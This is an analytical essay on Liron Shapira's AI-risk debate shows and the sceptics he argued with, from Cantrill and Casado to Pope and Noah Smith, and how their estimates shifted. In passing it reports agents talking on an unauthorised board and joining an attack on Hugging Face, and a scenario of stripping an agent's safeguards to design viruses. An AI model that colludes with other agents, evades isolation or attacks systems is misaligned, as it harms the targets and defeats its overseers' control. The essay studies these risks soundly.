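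Another bug made a network card start properly only some of the time. The card needed two resets in a row. Nobody at Oxide knew this, because the traditional start-up software in other computers had been sending two for years and Oxide had written its own. A third bug corrupted data throughout the system, and the team made progress only when someone with less expertise than the others noticed that the bad addresses looked alike.

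In these cases, Cantrill says, the documentation misled the team, and the solution should not have worked. He concludes that a superintelligence would never have suggested it. He credits Oxide's survival to its people's resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity, which are qualities the company hires for. He argues that a program lacks these qualities and the willpower to keep experimenting, so AI can be a useful tool for engineers but can't do engineering by itself.

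This is a much better argument than the one-line dismissals in the previous section. Cantrill argues from experience and identifies a step that many accounts of catastrophe cover too briefly. "The AI designs a pathogen", for example, leaves out years of experiments that fail for reasons nobody wrote down. Cantrill wrote afterwards that he had wondered whether fear of AI extinction would pass and leave his talk "attacking a strawman". The fear spread instead, and he hoped the talk would serve as a rebuttal.

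### Shapira's reply to Cantrill

Shapira answered the talk in January 2025 in a 65-minute episode, *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (Shapira, 2025). He reduces the talk to two claims, that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to do better than human teams, and that success comes from teamwork, character and resilience instead of intelligence. He adds, "I completely disagree".

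The summary is a little unfair. Cantrill claims in his title that intelligence is not enough, which is easier to defend than the claim that it doesn't matter. But he invited the misreading when he said at one point that Oxide's success with these bugs had nothing to do with the team's intelligence. If he had been there, he could have withdrawn that remark and kept the rest of his argument.

Nearly fifteen minutes of the episode are about regulation and authoritarianism. Cantrill calls a pause on AI research "brazenly authoritarian", and Shapira belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for one. That disagreement is about policy, and being right about it wouldn't make either man right about the danger. Shapira spends almost half an hour on Oxide's bugs, the value of teams and what AI might do in engineering.

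Shapira explains his reasoning most fully in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, an episode he has reissued. He starts by defining intelligence as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in enormous spaces of possibilities. He then argues that a fairly small number of genetic changes separate human brains from those of apes, and that these changes were enough to take people into space, so whatever AI still lacks may be small too. He adds that people manage without calculating what every atom will do because they know some physics and psychology and can combine what they know. An AI that did this as reliably as people would, he argues, be able to do what people do. He challenges anyone who disagrees to say in advance what the AI will be unable to do.

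By this definition, Oxide's engineers succeeded through intelligence. Suppose 40 pins might be at fault and each takes half a day to test. Testing them all takes 20 days, but an engineer who can narrow the list to 4 needs only 2 days. Curiosity, persistence and a willingness to doubt the manual all help to find the right pin, so Shapira can count them as part of intelligence. Cantrill uses the word for something closer to what an exam measures, and he says it would be ludicrous to hire people by exam. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what "intelligence" means.

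They also disagree about what machines will be able to do, and no definition can settle that. Cantrill's weakest step is the claim that a superintelligence would never suggest something that contradicts the documentation. Oxide's engineers began to doubt the documentation because everything consistent with it had failed, and a superintelligence could use the same ordinary reasoning.

His strongest point is that experiments take time. The brilliant engineer in the example still needs two days and somebody to attach the wires. A new pathogen would presumably need far more tests than a circuit board, and many would be slower. Greater intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed but doesn't eliminate them. Shapira's definition makes this easy to overlook, since searching a space of possibilities sounds like something done entirely by thinking.

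Developments since 2023 have counted against some of Cantrill's claims about the qualities programs lack. In the podcast *Okay, Doomer*, Cantrill and Leventhal (2023) said they wanted to see AIs help engineers before anyone worried about becoming obsolete. AI now helps a great deal, at least with software, and Cantrill has written guidance on using language models at Oxide. He also said in 2023 that programs lacked drive. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who often blogs about him, Cantrill complained in April 2026 that work takes these models no effort, so they keep adding to a system when a lazy human would look for something simpler.

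He had also said that he didn't see AI having teamwork. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was teamwork, although nobody wanted it, but it doesn't show that AI could get a new circuit board working without human help.

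Even if Shapira is right about engineering, he has not shown that AI will cause extinction, because he still has to answer the objections that Cantrill set aside. In June 2024, a listener called Danny sent Shapira a good version of one of them, the objection that AI has no arms or legs. Danny pointed out that a great football coach still loses if his players are chimpanzees or don't want to cooperate. An AI with money could hire people, as companies do, but it would need many of them to do what it wanted without anyone working out the purpose and stopping it.

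In September 2026 Cantrill responded to a former Anthropic employee who had written that many researchers there thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Willison reports that Cantrill objected that the man was not an expert on bioweapons or critical infrastructure, and argued that whoever raises the alarm has the burden of proof. Miles, in his comparison with bridges, puts the burden on whoever builds the system. These positions are compatible, because a company can owe the public evidence that its product is safe even if a person who predicts extinction also has to explain how it would happen.

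### Martin Casado and the heavy tail

Casado's recording was an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz. His main argument is that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most new situations are exceptions. He uses internet searches as an example. Suppose that out of 1,000 searches, 900 repeat the same 20 popular queries and the other 100 are all different. A system that has learned the 20 popular queries can handle 90% of the searches but only a sixth of the 120 distinct queries.

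Casado thinks this explains why AI keeps impressing people and then disappointing them. It learns the common cases quickly, but there are always more rare ones. He cites self-driving cars, which he said still cost three times as much to run as Uber after twenty years and about $100 billion of investment. He thinks language models learn the patterns in human writing and not the world it describes. He therefore expected gradual progress and opposed slowing it down.

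Shapira's best reply is that people face the same rare situations and cope with them. Casado says that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe", but engineers and investors make plans that work without simulating it. An argument that rules out superhuman engineering for this reason would also rule out human engineering. Shapira also asks how anyone decides that a task is too far from a model's training data. ChatGPT had invented names for his podcast, including "Machine Mayhem Meditations". He doubts that Casado's theory would have predicted this, even though it is easy to say afterwards that ChatGPT was just recombining familiar words.

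Shapira is less convincing when he explains the heavy tail using income, where a few billionaires are far richer than everyone else. Casado was talking about situations that are unlike one another, which is a different problem from a few extreme values on one scale. Shapira says he thinks he has paraphrased Casado accurately, but nobody else is on the episode to dispute it.

Nobody checks the facts either, although the host can pause the recording for as long as he likes. Casado says that Sebastian Thrun won a US government race for driverless vehicles around 2003 or 2004 by covering 1,200 miles. Thrun's team won it in 2005, over 132 miles. Shapira plays the clip without correcting it. Casado also mentions a paper linking a model's accuracy to how well its training text compresses, and Shapira replies after saying that he hasn't seen the paper.

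### Whose claims aged better

The original episode came out on 31 July 2024 under the neutral title "Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims". The reissue is dated 21 May 2026 on Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*, and its title accuses Casado of downplaying AI's abilities. In the accompanying note, Shapira says his claims have been "aging well", and he is mostly right about AI's abilities.

Casado said in 2024 that he hadn't seen AI work as a general knowledge worker. He said it might happen, but "that's just not how the universe tends to play out". AI agents now finish day-long software tasks, which is evidence against his view. He also thought that a model good at one scientific problem probably couldn't switch to a different one, but the best models of 2026 both write software and prove theorems. His own firm, a16z, now promotes a more ambitious view in its summary of an interview where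 he explains why AI coding could become a market worth several trillion dollars.

Shapira identified the missing abilities well. He said that AI couldn't yet review and correct its own output or reason reliably through many steps. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He also expected AI to keep improving on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that were easy for people and hard for machines. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88% on ARC, depending on how much computing power it used.

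Neither man was entirely right about cars. Shapira thought self-driving was probably a couple of years from working, and by spring 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. But he also said nobody would fully solve self-driving before general intelligence arrived. Waymo worked around the problem by choosing its cities carefully and keeping people on hand to help cars that get stuck. That fits Casado's view quite well, because the cars handle common situations and people help with the rare ones. Casado's point about cost was also unresolved, since Waymo had not shown that it could make a profit.

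Shapira's larger claim, that an AI slightly more general than today's would probably end humanity, has not been tested. In 2024 he said that people might have one year left or might have fifty, so almost nothing that happened by 2026 could have proved him wrong. He criticizes Casado for making no firm predictions, but declines to make one himself because he is too uncertain. His more specific forecasts have sometimes been wrong, and *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* has a chapter on his failed forecast about unemployment.

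Casado can change his expectations about the technology without becoming worried about extinction. According to a16z, he thinks debates about AGI often distract from better questions about how technology creates value. Shapira had hoped that a better understanding of intelligence would make Casado raise his P(doom), but there is no sign that he has.

### What critics and their followers did next

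Neither Cantrill nor Casado seems to have replied to Shapira's episodes. Admirers of Cantrill's talk wrote about it, but they were responding to Cantrill, not Shapira. Bardoloi (2023), in *Intelligence is not enough*, an engineer's blog post from more than a year before Shapira's episode, calls Cantrill a legend and agrees that AI is nowhere close to replacing engineers. Nielsen, in *Notes from Bryan Cantrill’s “Intelligence is not Enough”*, repeats with approval the claim that a superintelligence would never have suggested Oxide's solutions. That claim is the weakest step in the talk, so a reader like Nielsen could benefit from a rebuttal. There is no public sign that Cantrill's followers watched Shapira's episode.

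David Shapiro, a YouTuber unrelated to Shapira, had made a video calling a pause on AI "a spectacularly bad idea". Shapira answered it point by point on 16 August 2024. Shapiro responded, and by 22 August Shapira had released a second episode, of 68 minutes, answering the response and another of Shapiro's recordings. By then they had moved from the pause to whether a superintelligence would come to share human values by itself, which Shapiro thought likely. Shapira wrote in his description that they "continue to clash". Still, because Shapiro responded, as Cantrill and Casado had not, his viewers had a reason to look up the other side.

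The most productive response came from Keith Duggar, co-host of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. In September 2024, Shapira had spent two hours answering a video in which Duggar and his colleague Tim Scarfe discussed whether o1 can reason. One issue was whether a language model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, or a weaker kind of machine with fixed memory. Shapira spent another eleven minutes on that question a week later. In October, Duggar came on *Doom Debates* "instead of ignoring or blocking me", as Shapira put it. The chapter that begins nineteen minutes into the recording, just after they turn to Turing machines, is titled "Liron Concedes on a Point!"

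## Debates in which the critic answers back

Duggar could press Shapira about Turing machines because he was in the conversation. A critic who takes part can ask his own questions and give his P(doom) at the start and end, so listeners can see whether it changed. But the debates don't show how often an ordinary sceptic would change his mind. Each is a single case, Shapira chooses whom to invite, most guests arrive with a public position to defend, and there is no record of the critics who decline.

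### The Doom Train

Shapira uses what he calls the Doom Train to find out where he and a guest disagree. The train stands for the argument that AI will probably destroy humanity, and each stop is a claim the argument depends on. A passenger who rejects a claim gets off at that stop. On *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, a podcast hosted by Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, Shapira described five main stops.

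| Claim | Someone who gets off here thinks | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is coming fairly soon | This AI boom will fade like earlier ones | Robin Hanson, economist |
| Minds can be far cleverer than ours | Einstein was close to the limit | Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, in the 1970s |
| A very intelligent AI can have terrible goals | Intelligence brings decency with it | Noah Smith, economist |
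| It will seek power | Nobody gets a power-seeking AI without programming one | Richard Hanania, political writer |
| People will fail to align it in time | Engineers will work on the problem and succeed | Yann LeCun |

The third and fourth claims are the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Together the five stops cover the first three families of dismissal, but not attacks on the people who worry about AI risk.

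Shapira lets newcomers raise objections in whatever order they like, but he usually takes guests through the stops systematically. By his own account, more than half of what he says in a debate is an attempt to restate the guest's position and ask what follows from it. Pinning the position down can take the full two hours, after which he explains why he disagrees and the episode ends. The method is therefore better at finding disagreements than settling them. Brodski told Shapira that he had "train fatigue" and would rather hear about a guest's one or two biggest stops, and Shapira thought he had a point.

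Small differences at each stop can add up to a very large one at the end. If the stops formed a simple sequence, the probability of reaching the last station would be

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the probability of one claim, given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives every claim 90% ends up at 59%. Someone who gives every claim 60% ends up at 8%, even though he thinks each of them more likely than not. Shapira says the real structure is more of a lattice than a line. A person can also reach doom by a route that isn't on the train at all, as one of his guests did in 2026.

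### "Are you calling me a scammer?"

In April 2026 a YouTuber who calls himself Asian Dad Energy published *AI Doomerism is Getting Out of Control*. He had worked in software for more than twenty years, the last seven at a big technology company that then laid him off. He suspects the layoffs helped the company pay for its investment in AI. In Shapira's *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic*, recorded a couple of months after that video, he and Shapira talk for over an hour about jobs, the AI investment boom and whether language models are intelligent before they discuss AI doom.

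The guest thinks a language model only parrots intelligence, since it predicts the next word and nothing happens inside it when nobody prompts it, whereas a person floating in a sensory deprivation tank goes on thinking. Shapira told him to judge the machine by what it achieves, not by how it works inside, as one can judge an engine by the weight it moves. He also asked for an example of the "genuine innovation" that AI supposedly lacks. The guest offered two software patents, which he said were the only instances in his life. Shapira asked why those counted if OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, did not. The guest admitted that outsiders, and even inventors, find it hard to tell a new idea from a recombination of old ones. That admission badly weakens his case, because a limit nobody can detect in what an AI produces is no reassurance about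 what it might do.

Shapira then asked for his P(doom), and he said it was greater than 50%.

That made him at least as pessimistic as Shapira. Shapira read out the April video's line about "scammers and grifters" who sell AI doom for profit, and asked, "Are you calling me a scammer?" The guest said no, he was objecting to one version of doom, in which a superintelligence decides by itself to take over. When Shapira later asked who the worst offenders were, the guest wouldn't name anyone, and his criticism narrowed from people's motives to their storytelling. He cleared *Doom Debates* and said he meant well-produced videos that show exactly how an AI civil war would start or how an AI would think up a plague.

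In his own, equally grim story, the leaders of a country about to lose its power ask their best AI for a way to destroy their rivals for good. It finds one, perhaps a plague or a swarm of nanobots, which kills everybody. Shapira said the scenario was close to his own.

The guest did not accept the argument for AI risk because he thought AI has no agency, so a human always has to give it a purpose. Shapira replied that a single prompt, such as "Make me the dictator", would be enough for the software to do the rest. He described leaving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to investigate a problem for twenty minutes while he scrolled through social media, and asked which of them had shown more agency. The guest answered that the agent had derived its plans from its training data, while Shapira had supplied the initial purpose. He said he might reconsider if a system's logs showed thoughts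 arising without any input.

Shapira has the better argument about how dangerous this is. If a single instruction is enough to make an AI cause harm, it hardly matters that the AI would have done nothing without one, especially to somebody who thinks people will probably misuse it. But the guest's distinction matters for prevention. Governments and companies can try to keep powerful systems away from dangerous people, but a well-meaning owner is no protection against a system that comes to act against everyone's wishes. The guest's main remedy, helping people reach "an enlightened state of mind", would do nothing to stop such a system. His distinction also leaves out the cases in between, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. People had given those agents a task, but nobody wanted the attack.

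Towards the end, Shapira himself suggested there was at least a 20% chance that by 2050 somebody would prompt an AI to kill everyone and the AI would succeed. The guest agreed, though he thought it might take more than one prompt. He also said he would sign the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

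These concessions are weak evidence that the debate changed his mind, though they seem large for the man who made that video. He gave his figure of over 50% as soon as Shapira asked, the 20% was Shapira's number, and Shapira never asked for a second estimate. He answered Shapira's suggestion that he had changed his mind since April by saying that catastrophe was still in the future, while AI could already devastate economies and was affecting his own children. Shapira didn't change his position either. He accepted that an AI might never be conscious, but his argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

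However, the debate corrected the impression, given by the title of the guest's April video, that he was a sceptic.

### Hanson, Hanania and Israetel

Robin Hanson, who thinks the risk from AI is small, argued about it with Yudkowsky in 2008. Shapira wanted to revive that debate with himself in Yudkowsky's place. Shapira reviewed Hanson's writing and held practice debates, in one of which he argued Hanson's side. When he announced the two-hour debate in July 2024, he gave Hanson's P(doom) as under 1% and his own as about 50%. He thought the debate had brought out some of the reasons for the gap, "though by no means all".

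According to Shapira, Hanson gets off at the first stop because he has seen several AI booms come and go, and he seems to think there is an even chance of another hundred years without superintelligence. That can't be the main reason for the gap. If both of Hanson's figures refer to the coming century, a 50% chance of superintelligence and a less than 1% chance of doom imply that a superintelligence, once it exists, has less than a 2% chance of destroying humanity. Convincing him that superintelligence was certain to arrive would only double his estimate of doom, leaving it below 2%. Most of the disagreement must come from later stops, and the two men also discussed whether people could align an AI and whether it would be "above the law".

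Richard Hanania, president of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, disputes nearly every step of the argument for AI risk. In an earlier essay, *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he wrote that he had always found the arguments somewhat compelling but instinctively felt they were wrong, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) took him through seven objections in 43 minutes, including that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that alignment will be fairly trivial, that AIs will negotiate with people, and that several superintelligences would keep one another in check.

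It is very hard to change the mind of a guest whose doubts are spread across several objections. Suppose a guest has seven independent objections and gives each a 30% chance of being right. If doom requires all seven to be wrong, he should put its probability at 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If the host fully refutes one objection, the figure rises to 0.7⁶, or about 12%, a change of only about four points. Real objections tend to be connected, so a guest who turns out to be wrong about the limits of intelligence has some reason to trust his views on alignment less. Even so, a small change in P(doom) doesn't prove that the guest wasn't listening.

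Mike Israetel is an exercise scientist known from social media who expects AI to go well. Judging by the chapter list in Shapira's *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), the two spent more than an hour on how a superhuman AI would treat people, including whether it would cooperate with them and how long it would need their labour. The longest chapter, at 24 minutes, is about whether it would keep people around to study them. That would be little comfort, since humanity would still have permanently lost control of its future.

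Israetel came back in May 2026 for another two hours, in an episode Play Podcasts lists as "Will AI Kill Everyone, Or Make Everything Awesome?" Shapira got more engagement from him than from Cantrill or Casado, whose recordings Shapira had answered, though Israetel's return doesn't show that he agreed. He probably didn't feel ambushed the first time, since he chose to come back.

### Quintin Pope and the host's own update

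Pope debated Shapira on Twitter in October 2023, while Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. When Miles asked Shapira who had taught him something, Pope was one of the two critics he named. Pope knew Yudkowsky's writing well, so neither man had to explain the basics. Pope said at the start that he didn't expect to change his mind. Shapira released the recording in March 2026.

In Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope argues that developers have basically solved alignment by training models to imitate people and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. He compares this progress to that of car suspension. A 1960s suspension would work badly in a fast modern car, but engineers know how to build suspension and improve it as cars get faster.

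Shapira objected that feedback works only while people can judge the answers. He imagined approving a string of DNA that a future model had produced for use in an organism. The organism spreads and looks harmless, but two days later everyone dies. Pope replied that a model becomes good at something only if its training data separate good attempts from bad ones. Skill at designing organisms would have to come from such data, and people could understand at least some of the labels. On this view, a model can't become highly skilled in an area where people have no idea how to judge its work.

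Shapira's best counterexample was the moon landing. Beavers adapted to building dams over many generations, but no human ancestor had practised spaceflight. He concluded that a good enough reasoner can go far beyond what shaped it. Pope replied that most of what a beaver learns in its lifetime dies with it, whereas people pass their knowledge on, which allowed human abilities to advance much faster than evolution. This explains the moon landing without giving any reason to expect a similar leap from AI. It is a good reply, and Shapira probably would not have made it on Pope's behalf in a reaction episode.

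Later events have supported both men. Pope predicted that within five years an AI would be something like the best programmer in every language at once, only faster and cheaper, and today's coding agents come fairly close. AI has also since found proofs that were in no textbook, as Shapira expected a good reasoner to do. Pope could reply that he counts a system's own practice as data, as he did with MuZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. But if data include practice that a machine scores for itself, his claim that abilities stay close to the data rules out much less. The claim is also much less useful for safety, because people may not understand what the machine has learned from such practice.

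A guest whose main disagreement is with the last step of the argument may spend most of the debate on earlier steps. Pope wanted to spend as much time as possible on alignment, but the debate kept returning to an earlier step. Shapira wanted him to suppose that a superintelligence could take any goal and find the actions that achieve it, and then to say whether human feedback would still work. Pope found the premise too vague to accept. After about fifty minutes, he asked whether settling this would much change anyone's P(doom), since he thought even a brilliant reasoner would get its goals from its training. Shapira thought it would, and they carried on.

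Pope's P(doom) was 4%. He acknowledged some uncertainty about how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its data, but mostly kept his position. Shapira said at the end that he had "slightly updated" because Pope had made it "a little less impossible" to imagine a future in which people survive. Shapira's estimates hardly reflect this. He gave about 50% by 2040 in that debate and again in 2025, then 50% by 2050, plus or minus 30 points, with Asian Dad Energy in 2026. The later date makes the forecast slightly milder, but he didn't attribute the change to Pope, and a small update would be too small to detect within such a wide margin.

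Pope's estimates are also hard to compare. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of him, gives his estimate of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%. He may have become more optimistic since his 4% estimate, or "pure" may exclude dangers that the 4% included.

### Noah Smith's tenfold rise

Noah Smith, whose blog *Noahpinion* has about 441,000 subscribers, first debated Shapira in December 2025, when he put the chance of human extinction at 0.1%. He says he might have given 1% for the collapse of civilisation. He returned in March 2026 with a figure of about 10%, which covers either outcome. The fair comparison is therefore with the 1%, which makes the rise tenfold, as in the title of Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

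Shapira asked what Smith would have said a year earlier about the same dangers. Smith's answer, "Probably about ten percent," briefly made it seem that his estimate had not risen. Shapira said he had thought they were going to announce a big update, and Smith replied that Shapira was bad at asking about conditional probabilities. Smith meant that he would have been just as worried in 2025 if somebody had told him what AI agents would soon be like. He already knew about engineered viruses then, but he had not expected agents to work alone for so long while faithfully following a person's orders.

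Smith calls such an AI a genie. He considers it more dangerous than a godlike superintelligence because it obeys whoever commands it, whereas the superintelligence would have little reason to kill anyone. In his main scenario, an angry teenager disables an agent's safeguards and tells it to set up a shell company, design a hundred deadlier versions of the COVID virus and get a lab to post them to his house. Smith is therefore reassured when agents disobey people, although most safety creators find such disobedience alarming. He thinks a disobedient agent might refuse to help a murderer, and that small accidents would warn everyone before a large one.

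The way he arrived at the number was less impressive. He asked several AI models, whose estimates started at 1.5%, and by his own account "badgered" them up to 10%. Estimates that shift under pressure are weak evidence of the real risk. He also looked at a 2023 survey in which forecasts clustered around 0% and 10%.

Smith gives much the same reasons in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, though he doesn't mention debating Shapira. In 2023 he had argued that language models were not yet a threat to humanity because they could only talk. He now thinks he should have foreseen vibe-coding, in which a person describes a program and an AI writes it, since code is a language too. One of his new worries is that AI-written software will run the world's farm machinery after people have forgotten how to repair it.

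Events therefore seem to have moved Smith much more than the debate did. He still rejects Shapira's main argument, that a superintelligence would destroy humanity for purposes of its own, and complains that thinking about it distracted him from more likely dangers. The first debate may have helped by getting him to return to the subject, but there is no way to know whether he would have done so anyway. Like Asian Dad Energy, he reached a high P(doom) through reasoning that the Doom Train does not cover.

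Smith's new worry didn't make him like Shapira's approach any better. He called Shapira's and Yudkowsky's record of influencing policy "nil", and said that people in Washington ask him anxiously whether he is with "the Yudkowsky people". He argued that policymakers don't take drastic action over something unlike anything they have seen. He would first frighten them about bioterrorism with today's AI agents, and bring up superintelligence only if that worked. Shapira replied that some people in Washington do support the stronger message, a few of them only in private. Smith's evidence is his own conversations, so it can't settle which approach works better. But he and Shapira agreed that people should be more frightened than they are, and Smith thought that whether the risk was 10% or 50% made no practical difference to the direction policy should take.

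### Why guests rarely move

Shapira told Brodski and Zuber in 2025 that guests almost never changed their P(doom) during a debate. One guest's had gone up by five percentage points, which Shapira called "my greatest victory". He didn't name the guest, but it was probably Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, who went from 3% to 8% in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. They had argued about whether intelligence naturally leads to moral goodness, among other things.

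Robins also debated Shapira live at Manifest, a forecasting conference. Just afterwards, Robins set out his full reasoning in *My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why* and invited people who disagreed to do the same. In August 2026, Robins (2026) reported in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that his estimate had risen substantially in the year since. He measures the rise from the published 3.38%, not from the 8% he reached on the show, perhaps because the extra five points didn't last or because he regards the published number as the official one. In either case, his estimate rose more over the following year than it did during the episode.

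Shapira blames the way people argue. He says most guests try to score points or protect their egos, when they should name the belief their view depends on and let him attack it. He praised the guest whose view shifted for being willing to learn. Brodski thought it unrealistic to expect anybody to change their mind in one conversation. He had once believed in God and defended that belief online, and he gave it up only after months of returning to the arguments. Robins's history fits both explanations, since he was open to changing his mind on the show and then changed it further over a year.

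The host's manner may also play a part. Shapira compares himself to a "camper" in a shooting game, a player who stays in one place and shoots whoever comes past. A guest who faces that in public has good reason to be cautious.

Shapira seems to have changed his mind at least as often as his guests have. Besides the concession to Duggar and the small update after Pope, he says that the researcher David Duvenaud persuaded him to take gradual disempowerment seriously. This is the idea that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work, without any sudden seizure of power. Shapira's show had 167 episodes by June 2026, so he has had far more chances to be wrong than any guest, and his changes of mind don't necessarily show that he is more open-minded.

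At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) faced a circle of challengers, who each had only a few minutes to argue with him before half the audience raised flags to bring on the next person. One challenger, Slava, argued that future AIs will work in teams whose messages people can read and monitor. Shapira granted that such a system would be easier to inspect, but said he was more afraid of something like a computer virus that escapes its maker. Another, Ishan, asked why a network that starts out blank should end up wanting people dead and pretending otherwise. Shapira replied that five billion years ago nobody could have pointed to any life on Earth, yet things were heading toward life, and he thinks they are now heading toward superintelligent programs that copy themselves. Ishan said he saw no good evidence for this, and the flags went up just as Shapira began to respond.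 Short turns allow more objections, but the audience moved on from this one, which was among the best of the session, as soon as the two men reached the question of evidence.

None of this shows how the debates affected viewers. Shapira says that after many debates, each side's followers think their side won. He also believes in a "hidden audience of independents" whose minds change slightly with every episode, and he says they are the reason he does it. Brodski compared the show to the debates about atheism in the 2000s, which he thinks worked over time because the country gradually came to accept atheism. But much else changed in those years, and nobody can tell from the debates themselves how much they contributed.

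Shapira's independents could exist without anyone noticing them. Suppose 1,000 people watch an episode, with 450 supporting each side and 100 undecided. If the episode persuades 10 of the undecided, both groups of supporters will still say their debater won, and the comments will look much the same as if nobody had been persuaded.

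## Replies made on other people's channels

Safety creators can reach undecided people by appearing on channels those people already watch. Someone who opens *Doom Debates* has chosen a show about AI risk, whereas a science channel's followers come for the host and hear the guest as well. Other people's channels can also draw far more views. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, according to The Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). If only one in twenty of those 1.6 million views came from a sceptic, that would be 80,000 views, about ten times the total for ControlAI's own channel.

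A host also lends a guest some credibility, if only by taking them seriously. If the host challenges the guest, viewers hear their own doubts from somebody they trust and then hear the answers. Jubilee's *Middle Ground*, for which Shapira recorded an episode in 2024, goes further by seating people who disagree in the same room.

### Claire Berlinski's discussion group

Berlinski is a journalist who publishes *The Cosmopolitan Globalist*, a newsletter about world politics, and holds a weekly video call with its readers. In early 2026 she invited Shapira to make the case for AI risk to them. The blurb for Shapira's *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* calls the audience sharp and sceptical. Berlinski was already convinced. She had given the group reading beforehand and wanted to find a version of the argument short enough that "the light goes on".

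One member thought the danger was more like fifty years away than five, because his family had foreseen social media and misinformation in the mid-1990s and these had taken thirty years to become a serious problem. Shapira replied that intelligence on demand will change the world faster than instant communication did. Berlinski, the host, said it made no difference whether superintelligence took three years or fifty. Shapira disagreed, saying the speed matters a good deal to his argument because a century would leave time for research and repeated attempts. He was right to concede this, and a sceptic who expects slow progress therefore has a better objection than Berlinski allowed.

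Other members asked whether AI would run out of energy. Shapira said he would love that to happen, but Einstein's brain ran on twenty watts. The brain proves that great intelligence doesn't need much power, but not how soon engineers can match its efficiency, which was what the members wanted to know. Berlinski gave a more relevant answer. She said she had been counting on shortages herself until the Chinese company DeepSeek built a powerful model with limited chips, which she compared to making a nuclear bomb from "dirty socks and a piece of string".

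Someone else wondered whether a superintelligence might be kinder than people. Shapira answered that humans benefit from cooperating because even a dictator has to sleep and needs allies, whereas a single all-powerful AI would need nobody. Another member pointed out that there might be many AIs, which would put them in much the same position as people. Shapira thought one AI could seize the others' computers, as viruses have spread across the internet. He called this "very plausible" but gave no reason to think the other AIs would defend themselves badly.

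The most persistent objector called himself half convinced. He argued that people and their technology have always developed together, so AI may never branch off from us as we did from chimpanzees, and its goals may become too entangled with ours for it to want us gone. He asked what would separate the two. Shapira answered that people left the other animals behind because they can work out how to reach almost any outcome, while other animals fit a niche. The man then suggested giving AI so many competing objectives that no single one could dominate, and said he had started at 5% and was "probably higher now". Shapira later added that humans did take dogs and milk cows with them, but are now making artificial milk, and they never wanted the cockroaches. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes AI will keep people around out of habit, but it doesn't address the man's more practical idea about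 competing objectives.

Matteo, who shares Shapira's fears, objected for the sake of argument that research from Anthropic suggests AI failures will look like industrial accidents, because a system that goes wrong becomes incoherent rather than pursuing an evil plan. Shapira said he was "furious" that Anthropic had published it. He argued that developers will train the incoherence away, because nobody pays for an incoherent AI. Matteo called this a good answer. But a sceptic could ask why developers won't train away bad goals too, since nobody wants to pay for those either. Shapira would have to reply that developers can easily see incoherence but not a hidden goal, which is the point he and the sceptics most need to argue about.

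The one reported rise in the group is weak evidence of persuasion, because the man gave no new figure and went on arguing his side afterwards. Berlinski also kept asking whether anybody remained unconvinced. This drew out objections that might otherwise have gone unsaid, but she also showed everyone which answer she hoped for. Others were still not persuaded, including a member named Josh, who accepted that disaster was likely but thought there was too much uncertainty to be sure.

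Shapira added that accepting the risk often doesn't change what people do. He said his wife and in-laws accept that P(doom) is high but see nothing they could do about it, since no candidate they might vote for talks about AI.

Shapira can also reach another creator's audience by inviting that creator onto his own show. When the political streamer Destiny appeared on *Doom Debates*, Destiny's followers came to watch. Shapira says Destiny began with a P(doom) below 1% and ended by offering 5%. Shapira called him generous for this, and generosity may explain some of the change.

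### Donal O'Doherty plays devil's advocate

In November 2025, Shapira reposted his interview with O'Doherty, who hosts the *Collective Wisdom* podcast. O'Doherty said that many people where he comes from wouldn't know what a "doomer" was. He first had Shapira explain the term and the communities behind it, then spent nearly 34 minutes putting the usual objections to him. This suits newcomers, who hear the objections and the replies together. However, a devil's advocate can drop an objection as soon as he hears a reasonable reply, whereas Berlinski's half-convinced reader kept returning to his objection because he believed it.

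Early on, O'Doherty asked how anyone can draw conclusions from thought experiments that nobody can test, a doubt many sceptics share. Shapira answered with the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers could test it on Earth but not in its distant orbit, where it had to unfold correctly the first time, and it did. The example shows that careful people can reason reliably about something they have never tried. But those engineers understood the physics and had tested the parts, and nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligence. It is also an awkward example for Shapira, who told Berlinski's group that superintelligence is so dangerous because people won't get a second attempt, whereas the telescope's engineers succeeded on their first.

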